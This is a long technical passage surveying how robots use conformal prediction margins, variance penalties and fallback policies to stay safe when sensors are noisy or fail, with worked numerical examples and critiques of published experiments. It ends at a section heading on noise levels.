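Suppose engineers drive the delivery robot past pedestrians and measure the true distances with a surveying instrument. For each of 99 encounters, they divide the error of the network's prediction by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$. An error of 0.6 metres with a $\sigma$ of 0.3 gives a score of 2, and an error of 0.2 with a $\sigma$ of 0.4 gives 0.5. They sort the 99 scores and call the 90th smallest $q$. From then on, the robot uses $q\sigma$ as its margin.

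If $q$ is 2 and the network predicts 6 metres with a $\sigma$ of 0.3, the interval runs from 5.4 to 6.6 metres, and the planner should treat the pedestrian as 5.4 metres away. If $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 in the rain, the margin grows to 1.6 metres.

This covers 90% of new encounters if a new encounter's place in the sequence makes no difference. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 old scores. Ignoring ties, the new score is at most $q$ exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. For $n$ past errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the engineers would take the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

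The method assumes that the 100 encounters are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent encounters under the same conditions are exchangeable. The method does not require bell-shaped errors or an accurate network.

The guarantee would hold even if the network output random numbers for $\sigma$, so 90% coverage isn't evidence that $\sigma$ contains any information. With random numbers, the margins would be too wide in easy cases and too narrow in hard ones. If the network doubled every $\sigma$, $q$ would halve and the margins would stay the same. Calibration therefore corrects overconfidence that is the same everywhere, but not overconfidence that varies with distance, like that of the depth model MonoProb in the previous section.

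The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 encounters the engineers might have recorded. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points according to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates. They recommend using about 1,000 past errors, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

### New faults break the guarantee

Suppose all the calibration encounters took place in dry weather, and rain triples the errors. An encounter in rain is not exchangeable with the calibration encounters, because its score tends to rank near the top. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a correct $\sigma$ in dry weather, which makes $q$ about 1.645.

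| Errors | Predicted $\sigma$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As in calibration | As in calibration | 90% |
| Three times as large | Three times as large | 90% |
| Three times as large | Twice as large | 73% |
| Three times as large | Unchanged | 42% |

The guarantee still holds in the rain if $\sigma$ grows in proportion to the errors, because the scores then stay the same. A silent fault is worse because $\sigma$ doesn't grow with the error. After one second, the frozen distance reading from the first section is off by 2 metres, but $\sigma$ is still 0.3, so the margin is still only 0.5 metres.

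Including rain in the calibration data restores 90% coverage overall, but not in rain. If it rained in a tenth of the encounters and $\sigma$ doesn't change with rain, $q$ rises only to about 1.93, which gives 95% coverage in dry weather and 48% in rain. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the intervals always cover 90% of the population and never cover the rest. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible input is impossible in general, but engineers can calculate a separate $q$ for each condition that the software can recognise.

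Missing inputs are such a condition if the software flags them. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved that average coverage holds when software fills the gaps with estimates, but found that coverage tends to be too low for some combinations of missing inputs. They restore coverage for each combination by artificially removing more values from the data. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) guarantees the target coverage whenever a given input is missing, provided every combination of missing inputs has some chance of occurring. Neither result extends to gaps that follow a new pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), systematic gaps in a single column of medical training data lowered coverage by more than 8% at a target of 80%, even for a method designed for missing values.

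### Adjusting the error rate during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeable data. Their method checks after every prediction whether the interval contained the true value, and adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$ used for the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their choice of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

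For any data, the share of misses after $T$ predictions differs from the target by at most $(\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, which is $181/T$ in this example. For a robot that makes ten predictions a second, the bound is 30 percentage points after a minute and one percentage point after half an hour.

If every prediction misses from some moment on, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero after 23 misses and the interval becomes infinitely wide. That takes 2.3 seconds, about as long as the robot in the first section had before it reached the pedestrian. A larger $\gamma$ would shorten this delay but make the margins fluctuate more. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adapts to shifts whose size is unknown and changes over time.

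Predicted variance is still useful here because a good estimate widens the interval before the first miss, while the update reacts only after one. When Gibbs and Candès forecast stock market volatility, coverage stayed near 90% if they divided each error by the predicted variance, but varied much more if they used the plain error.

The method needs the true value after every prediction, though. A robot that predicts a pedestrian's position one second ahead can approximate the true value by measuring the position a second later. If the sensor has failed, the robot can't take that measurement. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) notes that, in the field, nobody can check a forecast for a failed sensor against the true value.

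False feedback can do more harm than no feedback. Suppose the robot waits at a crossing for a minute while its distance sensor is stuck at 5.8 metres. The software predicts that same distance and counts a success 600 times in a row. This raises $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.4, so the robot sets off with a margin meant to cover 60% of errors instead of 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) focuses on feedback errors.

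*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) introduced a version that works when true values arrive only some of the time. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) explains that the update divides $\gamma$ by the probability that the value arrives, so a robot that gets feedback half the time makes corrections twice as large. This assumes that gaps occur independently over time, which suits scattered packet losses but not a dead sensor. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) points out that such methods still depend on observations that arrive after their predictions, and proposes querying for the true value instead. A robot could do this if it had a second sensor or could ask a person.

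### Planning around moving obstacles

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) applied these margins to motion planning in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. A network predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians, and the planner kept the robot away from each predicted position by a margin calculated from past errors. To keep the failure rate of a 20-step run below 5%, they allowed each step a failure rate of 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration runs, this made each step's margin the fifth-largest error for that step.

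The margins covered the full paths in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6% against a target of 95%. They were wider than necessary because the calculation adds the failure rates of all the steps, as if two steps never failed in the same run. Replanning at every step reduced the average cost, which penalised high speeds, from 414 to 367.

In a second experiment, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this controller. The car drove for 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues calculated margins for only 30 because calibration data was scarce. They also used the smallest of several margins for each look-ahead time and let the planner relax the constraint if necessary. They didn't run the car without a margin, so it isn't clear how many violations the margin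 prevented.

Both experiments scored predictions by the distance between predicted and true positions, without using a predicted variance. The margin therefore depended on how far ahead the robot was planning, and noisier input would not have widened it.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) added the online update in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. The planner can't measure a forecast's error until the predicted moment arrives, so it scores its earlier forecasts of the present. The guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead, and only on average over time. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting.

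| Source of the margin | Planner found a feasible plan, 2.5% and 5% permitted failures | Frisbee avoided when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Online conformal prediction | 83.8%, 80.9% | 99.2%, 100% |
| Variance from resampled errors | 87.4%, 90.3% | 100%, 100% |
| Kalman filter | 97.1%, 97.6% | 100%, 100% |

In Dixit and colleagues' drone test, the calibrated margin improved efficiency but not safety. They emphasise that the drone avoided the frisbee without keeping so far away, with its closest approach averaging 55% to 64% of the distance with the Kalman filter. But it had no feasible plan in 16% to 19% of runs, compared with about 3% for the Kalman filter, and the avoidance rates exclude those runs. They attribute these failures to sudden changes in the margins when $\gamma$ is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

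The update also treats all misses alike. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) replace $\mathrm{err}_t$ with $\mathrm{err}_t(1+\beta c)$, where $c$ is the severity of a safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$ and the numbers above, a miss without a violation lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, and a miss with a violation of severity 0.5 lowers it by 0.0295. They report fewer and less severe violations than with the standard update. However, the method responds more strongly only after a violation has occurred, and the first violation may already be a collision.

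### Calibrated control with imperfect perception

A small improvement in the margin can prevent a collision. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) tested a planner for a robot that balances on a ball. In one scenario, an obstacle moving parallel to the robot's path suddenly turned across it. A planner that assumed constant velocity let the robot overlap the obstacle by 4.1 centimetres. With a conformal margin, the robot began evading earlier and cleared the obstacle by 0.8 centimetres. Perfect foresight would have left a gap of 14.1 centimetres.

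Wider margins can also leave a robot unable to act. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, simulated a small robot standing in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network classified each camera image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Calibration turned the network's output into a set of plausible combinations, and a filter allowed only actions that were safe for all of them. Raising the target coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck with no permitted action. At 95% it completed more runs than a robot whose filter used only the network's best guess, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

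The filter undermines the guarantee because it changes where the robot goes, and so which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the filter switched on and repeating the process, but they leave open whether this would restore the guarantee.

Other researchers reduce unnecessary caution by calibrating separately for different situations. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note that perception error often depends on the vehicle's state; for example, a camera image may blur at high speed. They used separate error bounds for different states, which gave a narrower range of predicted paths for a one-tenth-scale racing car than bounds that varied only with time.

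*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) similarly varies the safety margin for simulated robots that follow a leader by camera. Errors were larger when the leader was near the edge of the image, so the method uses wider margins there and narrower ones in the middle. The robots kept formation more often than with a single margin. However, the software chooses the margin from the leader's estimated position. If a fault makes a leader at the edge appear to be in the middle, the robot uses the narrow margin even though the error is large.

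These guarantees also assume that the sensors keep working as they did during calibration. Suganda and Hu require the sensing system to be the same in calibration and in use. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires measurement noise to stay below a fixed limit, but the error of a frozen reading grows as long as the pedestrian keeps moving.

### Coverage in the run where a sensor fails

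A guarantee of 95% coverage can hold even if the margin is too small every time a sensor fails. If a sensor fails in 1% of a robot's trips, and the margin is too small in all of those trips and in 4% of the others, it is too small in just under 5% of all trips. The online method has a similar weakness within a single trip. The 23 misses in a row from the earlier example would be less than 0.4% of the 6,000 predictions the robot makes in ten minutes, far below the permitted 10%, but the robot can hit someone in those 2.3 seconds.

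*When Sensors Fail* (Huang and Chang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts from traffic and air-quality sensors. It calculates margins from errors divided by $\sigma$ and targets 90% coverage.

| Data | Coverage of all forecasts | Coverage after more than 12 missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (traffic) | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| AQI-36 (air quality) | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| AQI-437 (air quality) | 91.9% | 79.3% |

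Even these figures include only forecasts for which a true value later arrived. After long outages in the traffic data, one arrived for 7.6% of forecasts, so the coverage of all forecasts made after such outages could be anywhere from 7% to 99%. Huang and Chang also ran a stricter test that allows any dependence between readings. It was inconclusive in 26 of 30 cases, and the other four had no true values, so the differences in the table are suggestive but not proven.

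In principle, a very high overall target can protect the rare trips with a broken sensor. If these are 1% of all trips and the margin fails in at most 0.1% of all trips, it can fail in at most a tenth of the trips with a broken sensor. But this target requires at least 999 calibration trips, about ten of them with the fault, and the fault must be as common in use as it was in calibration.

Causing the fault on purpose is more practical. Engineers could freeze the distance sensor in 99 test encounters and calculate a separate $q$ from the errors. This $q$ would be much larger than the normal one, since an error of 2 metres with a $\sigma$ of 0.3 gives a score of 6.7. The robot can use the larger $q$ only if its software detects that the sensor has frozen.

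## Simulated navigation with a penalty on variance

A planner can predict the collision probability of each candidate motion, add a penalty for uncertainty, and pick the motion with the lowest total. This method doesn't require calculating a margin, detecting faults, or calibration, but it relies on the variance rising by itself when the input is bad.

### Learning from slow collisions

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, designed such a planner for drones and cars that learn to avoid obstacles by sometimes hitting them. A robot needs to experience collisions before it can predict them, but a fast collision can destroy it. The planner should therefore keep the robot slow until its predictions are reliable, so that early collisions do little damage.

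The predictor is a small neural network. Its input is a camera image (16 by 16 grey pixels for the drone) and a planned sequence of velocity commands. Its raw output $f$ can be any number, and the logistic function $L(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into a collision probability. For their simulations, Kahn and colleagues trained 50 such networks, each on a different random resample of the recorded flights (a technique called bootstrapping), and ran them with Monte Carlo dropout. The planner then uses a pessimistic probability,

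$$\tilde{P} = L(\bar{f} + \lambda_{\text{std}}\, s_f),$$

where $\bar{f}$ and $s_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw outputs.

Computing the standard deviation before applying the logistic function matters when the predicted probabilities are all low. Suppose two networks output −8 and −4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%. The variance of these probabilities is only 0.00008, so a penalty on it would do almost nothing. But the raw outputs have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\lambda_{\text{std}} = 2$, the pessimistic probability is $L(-2)$, or 12%, compared with 0.25% from the mean alone.

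The planner multiplies this probability by the squared speed:

$$C = C_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\tilde{P}\,v^2.$$

Suppose the target speed is 2 m/s, the penalty for missing it is $(v-2)^2$, and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ is 5. If $\tilde{P}$ is the same at every speed, the best speed is $2/(1+5\tilde{P})$. This is 1.98 m/s at a probability of 0.25% and 1.25 m/s at 12%. The robot slows down even if it is equally uncertain about every direction.

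In the simulation, a drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s, choosing among 190 straight paths with different angles and speeds. Without the penalty, it came close to the target speed but collided at high speed during training. With the penalty, it collided at lower speeds. If the penalty's weight was too large, the drone took longer to learn the task and never reached the target speed.

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether any penalty that slowed the drone would have worked as well as one based on variance. They replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer but reduced performance a lot. Raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ instead, without using uncertainty, didn't reduce collisions.

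These controls are better than those in most later studies, but the first is weaker than it appears. Adding 100 to the raw output makes the collision probability practically 100% for every path, so the drone not only slows down but also loses the information about where the cylinder is. A fairer control would keep the ordinary predictions and use a fixed speed limit to slow the drone by the same amount.

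The method also worked on real vehicles, with smaller ensembles of five networks. With the penalty, a quadrotor with a target speed of 1.6 m/s had substantially fewer collisions during training, but it approached that speed more slowly and ended up short of it. A pilot took over before imminent crashes, and each intervention counted as a collision. A one-tenth-scale car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the penalty and drove about as fast as without it. The 13% figure comes from only two training experiments per setting, each with about 15 minutes of driving.

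The cameras worked normally throughout. The variance was high because the robots had little experience, so the experiments don't show whether it would also rise if a camera became noisy.

### Eleven headings and one hundred predictions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) applies the idea to navigation around moving pedestrians and tests it with degraded observations. The simulated robot receives a pedestrian's position, velocity and radius, along with the relative position of its own goal. It chooses among eleven short motions that differ in heading.

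Five recurrent networks, which process the latest observations in sequence, predict whether each motion will end in a collision. As in the earlier method, each network trains on its own resample of the data, and the planner runs each one 20 times with dropout. This gives 100 collision probabilities per motion, and computing them takes 32 milliseconds on average. The planner picks the motion with the lowest value of

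$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + 25\,\mathrm{E}(P) + 2\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $\mathrm{E}(P)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ are the mean and variance of the 100 probabilities and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal.

Here is one choice with invented numbers, taking time in seconds.

| | Straight on | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean collision probability | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Time to goal | 5 | 6 |
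| 200 × variance | 8 | 2 |
| 25 × mean | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 × time | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | **20.5** | **17** |
| Total without the variance term | 12.5 | 15 |

The robot goes left, although this takes longer and has a slightly higher predicted risk. At these weights, a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points) carries the same penalty as one second of delay or 8 percentage points of collision probability.

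With these weights, the planner would choose a unanimously predicted collision over an even chance of one. If half of the predictions are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 0.25 and the motion scores 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 before adding the time. If all 100 predictions are 1, the variance is zero and the motion scores only 25. When predictions are only 0 or 1, any split with more than an eighth of them at 1 scores worse than a unanimous prediction of collision. This does no harm if another motion is clearly safe, but a planner shouldn't depend on that. The formula of Kahn and colleagues avoids the problem because its pessimistic probability can't exceed 1. Whether a variance penalty is rational at all is a separate question, which depends on repeated trips and on whether the mean prediction is biased.

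### Why the speed term went

Lütjens and colleagues deliberately left out the multiplication by speed. They argue that slowing down or stopping isn't always safe, for example on a highway or near someone who means harm. Their robot instead steers away from directions for which its networks' predictions differ.

As a result, variance affects the choice only if it differs between headings. If bad input raised the variance equally for all eleven motions, only the speed-dependent cost would make the robot more cautious.

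In a small experiment, Lütjens and colleagues showed how such differences can arise. They trained a simpler network only on obstacles to the robot's right and then placed one on its left. The network predicted both collisions and safe passages for motions that would have hit the obstacle, but its predictions for motions toward the obstacle also had high variance. In an example with noisy observations of a moving obstacle, the variance was also higher for motions toward the obstacle than for those into free space.

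The penalty can also interfere with learning, since a robot that avoids uncertain motions collects no data on where they lead. Lütjens and colleagues therefore started training with a variance weight of −50,000, which rewards disagreement and so encourages exploration, and raised it steadily to 200. They tested this on a robot that started close to a static obstacle blocking the way to its goal. Training got stuck at a collision rate of 80% with a constant weight and reached a lower rate with the rising weight.

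### Four faults that training didn't include

For the main tests, the robot trained with a pedestrian who cooperated by also moving out of the way. The observations during training were clean. Lütjens and colleagues then degraded them in four ways:

- They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to the position and 0.5 m/s to the velocity.
- They dropped observations at random with a probability of 20%.
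- They masked the pedestrian's velocity.
- They masked the pedestrian's position.

To measure overall uncertainty, they summed the variances of the eleven motions at each time step, then averaged the sums over 20 training sessions with different random starting values and 50 test runs each. The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.25, so the sum can't exceed about 2.75. The table compares the measured sums with this maximum and gives the average penalty they imply per motion.

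| Observations | Summed variance | Share of ceiling | Average penalty per motion | Collisions compared with a robot without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.363 | 13% | 6.6 | About equal |
| Noise | 0.820 | 30% | 14.9 | Fewer |
| Masked velocity | 1.37 | 50% | 24.9 | Fewer |
| Dropped observations | 1.93 | 70% | 35.1 | About equal |
| Masked position | 2.41 | 88% | 43.8 | Fewer |

The variance rose in all four cases, even though the networks had never trained on any of these faults. The increases were large compared with the variation between measurements, whose standard deviation was at most 0.134. This is good evidence for the first link, from degraded input to higher variance, at least for faults this severe.

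A larger increase in variance didn't mean that the penalty helped more. Noise roughly doubled the variance, and the penalty prevented collisions. Dropped observations raised the variance more than fivefold, but the robots with and without the penalty collided about equally often. Both did well in that test, perhaps because four out of five observations still arrived and the networks process a history of past positions. The variance in that test reflected how unusual the input was but not how dangerous the situation was. The robot with the penalty did reach the goal faster.

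With the position masked, the variance was so close to the ceiling that it could rise little further if conditions got worse. The average variance penalty of 43.8 was also much larger than the penalty of 25 for a collision that was certain to happen, so disagreement between predictions could easily dominate the choice of heading.

A variance this high also constrains the mean. Probabilities with a mean of 5%, for example, can't have a variance above 0.0475. The average variance reached 0.219 with the position masked, so the average predicted collision probability must have been between 32% and 68%. A planner that used only the mean would therefore also have had a high predicted collision risk to act on, if its networks responded to the missing position in the same way. The variance could still help a planner choose between headings.

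It is harder to explain why masking the position led to fewer collisions, because the robot needs some idea of where the pedestrian is to steer away. It still had the pedestrian's velocity, and the networks may have learned where pedestrians usually walk, but the summed variances can't show whether either helped.

### The uncooperative pedestrian

Lütjens and colleagues open their paper with the example of an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle, unlike anyone in the training data. But when they replaced the cooperative pedestrian with one who never moved aside, the variance did not rise significantly.

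They suggest two explanations. Dropout is known to be overconfident on unfamiliar input. The input may also have been familiar, because a cooperative pedestrian who is still far away walks in a straight line too. Until the pedestrian gets close, someone who will step aside can produce exactly the same observations as someone who won't.

This limits what variance can do even with perfect sensors. Disagreement between networks can reveal unusual input, but here the observations were ordinary and only the pedestrian's later behaviour was different. A frozen or slightly biased distance reading could go unnoticed in the same way, though the tests included neither fault.

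### What else could explain the safety gain

The two robots also trained differently, which weakens the comparison. The robot without the penalty had a variance weight of zero throughout training, so it missed the early exploration that the negative weight produced, and its networks learned from different experiences. This is less worrying because the two robots did about equally well on clean observations, but their training might still have affected how they did on degraded ones. A cleaner test would switch the penalty on and off in one trained robot.

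The simulation also didn't include a robot that was always cautious. Treating every pedestrian as, say, 30 centimetres wider than observed would have been a better comparison than a fixed speed limit, since the motions differed only in heading.

Each run had only one moving obstacle. With several pedestrians, all eleven headings might have a high variance, leaving the planner no clearly safe direction. Each fault was also tested at only one severity, so it is unclear whether the variance rises steadily as noise increases or only once the noise is large.

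### A rebuilt ensemble with much less variance

In *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019) rebuilt the ensemble as a baseline for their own method. They kept the five networks, the 20 dropout runs, the eleven headings and the weights of 200 and 25, but replaced the time to the goal with the distance to it, with a weight of 3.

The paper's method uses a single recurrent network that stores a mean and a variance for every connection weight and passes both forward to the prediction. It needs one run instead of 100. That run took 30 milliseconds, compared with 120 for the ensemble when its runs were not in parallel.

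Both systems trained with a cooperative obstacle. In the tests, the obstacle started from random positions and moved in a straight line without avoiding the robot. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp then added noise, or set between one and eight of the last eight observations to zero. The table shows the average variance and the predicted collision probability that would add the same penalty at these weights.

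| Test | Ensemble: variance | Equivalent collision probability | Single Bayesian network: variance | Equivalent collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.002 | 1.6% |
| Uncooperative obstacle | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.003 | 2.4% |
| The same with noise | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.006 | 4.8% |
| The same with five observations set to zero | 0.007 | 5.6% | 0.039 | 31% |

As in the original study, the ensemble's variance didn't respond to the uncooperative obstacle. But it didn't respond to noise either, and it was still tiny when most of the recent observations were replaced by zeros. In the original study, familiar input alone had an average variance of 0.033 per motion, about 30 times as much as here. The two teams may have recorded variance differently, but a gap this large suggests that the method is sensitive to details of training and architecture. The effect of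 a weight of 200 can therefore range from dominating the decision to barely affecting it, depending on the implementation.

The noise itself could explain part of the difference. The robot and the obstacle started training runs 0.5 units apart, and the noise in the table had a standard deviation of 0.005 units, 1% of that distance. However, the Bayesian network's variance doubled with the same noise and kept rising as the noise increased, while the ensemble's did not.

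An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty can also stay high throughout a test, as it did in the graded noise tests of *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A penalty on variance can't make the robot more cautious when the input gets worse if the variance hardly changes, whether it stays high or low.

The robot with the Bayesian network had fewer collisions than the one with the ensemble, both with noise and with missing observations, and it passed the uncooperative obstacle at a greater distance. Its better uncertainty estimates may explain this, as Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp claim, but its collision predictions were also better. On familiar input it had no collisions, false alarms or missed collisions, which the ensemble didn't achieve. A robot with more accurate predictions would be safer even if it ignored the variance, and the experiment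 didn't test the Bayesian network without the variance penalty.

The Bayesian network's variance also rose too little. With five observations set to zero, its average log-likelihood dropped from 0.69 to −8.8. A calibrated model with an average variance of 0.039 would have scored above zero. So the penalty grew in the right conditions, but the variance it used was still far too low.

### Including the sensor's stated error

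In the planners described so far, the variance comes only from disagreement between networks. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) adds the uncertainty that the drone's state estimator reports for the drone's speed and turning rate. The planner runs the collision predictor at the estimated values and at values above and below them, spaced according to the reported uncertainty. It repeats this with five dropout masks. The total variance is high when the predicted risk changes a lot between these runs. The cost of a motion is the mean risk plus a weight times the standard deviation. Earlier collisions count more than later ones in this cost.

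Nguyen and colleagues compared this planner in simulation with a simpler version that ignored both kinds of uncertainty. They ran each one 20 times per environment, for up to 100 seconds per run.

| Environment | Planner | Runs with a collision | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacles, correct speed and turning rate | Without uncertainty | 0 of 20 | 100 s |
| | With uncertainty | 0 of 20 | 100 s |
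| New obstacles, wrong speed and turning rate | Without uncertainty | 20 of 20 | 25.9 s |
| | With uncertainty | 10 of 20 | 62.9 s |

In the second environment, the speed estimate was always 1 m/s too low. For a drone flying at its reference speed of 1.25 m/s, the planner would receive a speed of 0.25 m/s. The planner can account for this bias in advance because it also checks what would happen if the drone were faster than estimated. This works only if the reported uncertainty is large enough to include the true speed, a condition a Kalman filter must also meet to handle biases.

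This is a large improvement, although half of the runs still ended in a collision. Nguyen and colleagues introduced the new obstacles and the wrong speed together, so it isn't clear which part of the method was responsible. The new obstacles should affect the disagreement between dropout runs, while the wrong speed should affect the part of the variance that comes from the state estimator. They also didn't test a planner that always assumed a somewhat higher speed, which might have avoided many of the same collisions without calculating any variance. They flew a real drone through cluttered corridors and 110 metres of an underground mine, but without a comparison planner.

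This planner also responds only to differences between motions. It discards every motion whose cost exceeds the lowest one by more than a set amount, then picks the remaining motion closest to the goal direction.

### Disagreement about value

Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026), in *HypEMBER*, penalise disagreement about an action's total value instead of its collision risk. Their system has five networks that each propose an action and five that estimate how much reward an action will bring over the rest of the run. During training, the system prefers actions whose value estimates disagree, as Lütjens and colleagues did with their negative weight. After training the sign changes, and it picks the proposed action with the highest

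$$\text{mean value} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, an action whose estimates average −50 with a standard deviation of 4 scores −51. An action whose estimates average −50.5 with a standard deviation of 1 scores higher, at −50.75.

The test problems come from fluid dynamics. In the first, eight actuators have to bring a chaotic system to rest using readings from eight sensors. The system obeys the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which can describe flame fronts. In the second, a particle has to reach a target in a flow with two swirling currents. Botteghi and colleagues did all training without noise, then added noise of up to 40% of the signal to the sensor readings, to the physical parameters that the system receives as input, or to both.

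They also made the comparison that the pedestrian study lacked, by running the same trained networks with and without the penalty. Without it, the system averages the five proposed actions. In the first problem, the penalty helped when the sensor readings were noisy, with or without errors in the parameters, but not when only the parameters were wrong. In the second problem, it helped slightly. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the standard deviation, because the penalised version picks one of the five proposals while the other averages them. Comparing $\lambda = 0.25$ with $\lambda = 0$ would isolate it.

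Sensor noise raised the disagreement between value estimates and lowered their mean, but the penalty couldn't replace the lost information. The table shows rewards from one example run per condition, where values closer to zero are better. SUNRISE is an older ensemble method that averages its proposed actions after training, and HypeRL has no such ensemble.

| Problem and condition | HypEMBER | SUNRISE | HypeRL |
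|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic system, no noise | −53.6 | −59.4 | −52.6 |
| Chaotic system, sensor noise | −67.1 | −70.8 | −68.1 |
| Chaotic system, wrong parameter | −61.1 | −73.7 | −66.7 |
| Particle, no noise | −9.8 | −8.8 | −44.7 |
| Particle, sensor noise | −315.9 | −629.8 | −376.6 |
| Particle, wrong parameters | −9.1 | −8.3 | −155.2 |

The noise level was 20% for the chaotic system and 40% for the particle. HypEMBER had the highest reward under sensor noise on both tasks, but on the particle task its loss was about 32 times as large as without noise. The comparison with and without the penalty is better evidence for the penalty's effect, because the three methods differ in more than the penalty and single runs can be unrepresentative.

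Reward also doesn't measure safety here, because it combines distance from the target with control effort, and neither problem involves people or collisions. Lütjens and colleagues had considered penalising disagreement in value estimates but decided against it, because value mixes several objectives and the uncertainty would no longer be specifically about collisions. For example, if some of a delivery robot's networks predicted that a detour would take 10 seconds and others predicted 14, the penalty would make the detour less attractive, even if every network predicted that it was the safest route.

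## Simulated navigation with a switch to a fallback policy

A switch to a fallback policy compares the variance with a fixed threshold, so unlike a penalty, it can respond when bad input raises the variance of every motion equally. The outcome then depends on the threshold and on how well the fallback works.

### Uncertainty about which way to turn

Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues tested such a switch on a simulated robot among walking people in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, the robot's policy outputs a speed and a change of heading. The researchers trained this policy by trial and error with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that draws each action from a bell-shaped distribution. In ordinary PPO, only the distribution's mean depends on the observation. Flögel and colleagues made the variance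 depend on it too, which made training unstable because a large variance makes actions almost random. They therefore capped the variance and added a penalty that pushes it towards zero more strongly as training goes on.

They then obtained 20 predictions per observation, either from one network with dropout or from an ensemble of 20 networks, and split the variance into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty using the standard method.

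Both numbers measure how uncertain the policy is about whether the robot should turn left or right, which can differ from how uncertain it should be about a person's position. Flögel and colleagues therefore also measured how much the network's internal features varied between the 20 runs. This "feature uncertainty" can be high even when all 20 runs produce the same turn.

The robot switches to its fallback policy if all of these conditions hold:

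- The epistemic uncertainty of the heading or the feature uncertainty, smoothed over recent steps, exceeds its threshold (0.03 and 0.3 for dropout).
- A person is near. The test adds half the relative speed to the distance and compares the sum with 0.9.
- The person and the robot are getting closer.

Two signs in the published formulas look wrong. The third condition, as printed, is true when the distance is growing. In the second condition, a higher relative speed makes the sum larger, so the robot would switch later for a faster person. At a distance of 0.5 metres, it would switch at a relative speed of 0.6 m/s but not at 1 m/s.

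The fallback policy is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), which excludes velocities that would lead to a collision, assuming that people do their share to avoid one. For extra caution, it treats each person as 1.5 times as wide as observed. Flögel and colleagues decided against simply slowing the robot down, for much the same reason as Lütjens and colleagues.

### Noise from 0 to 2

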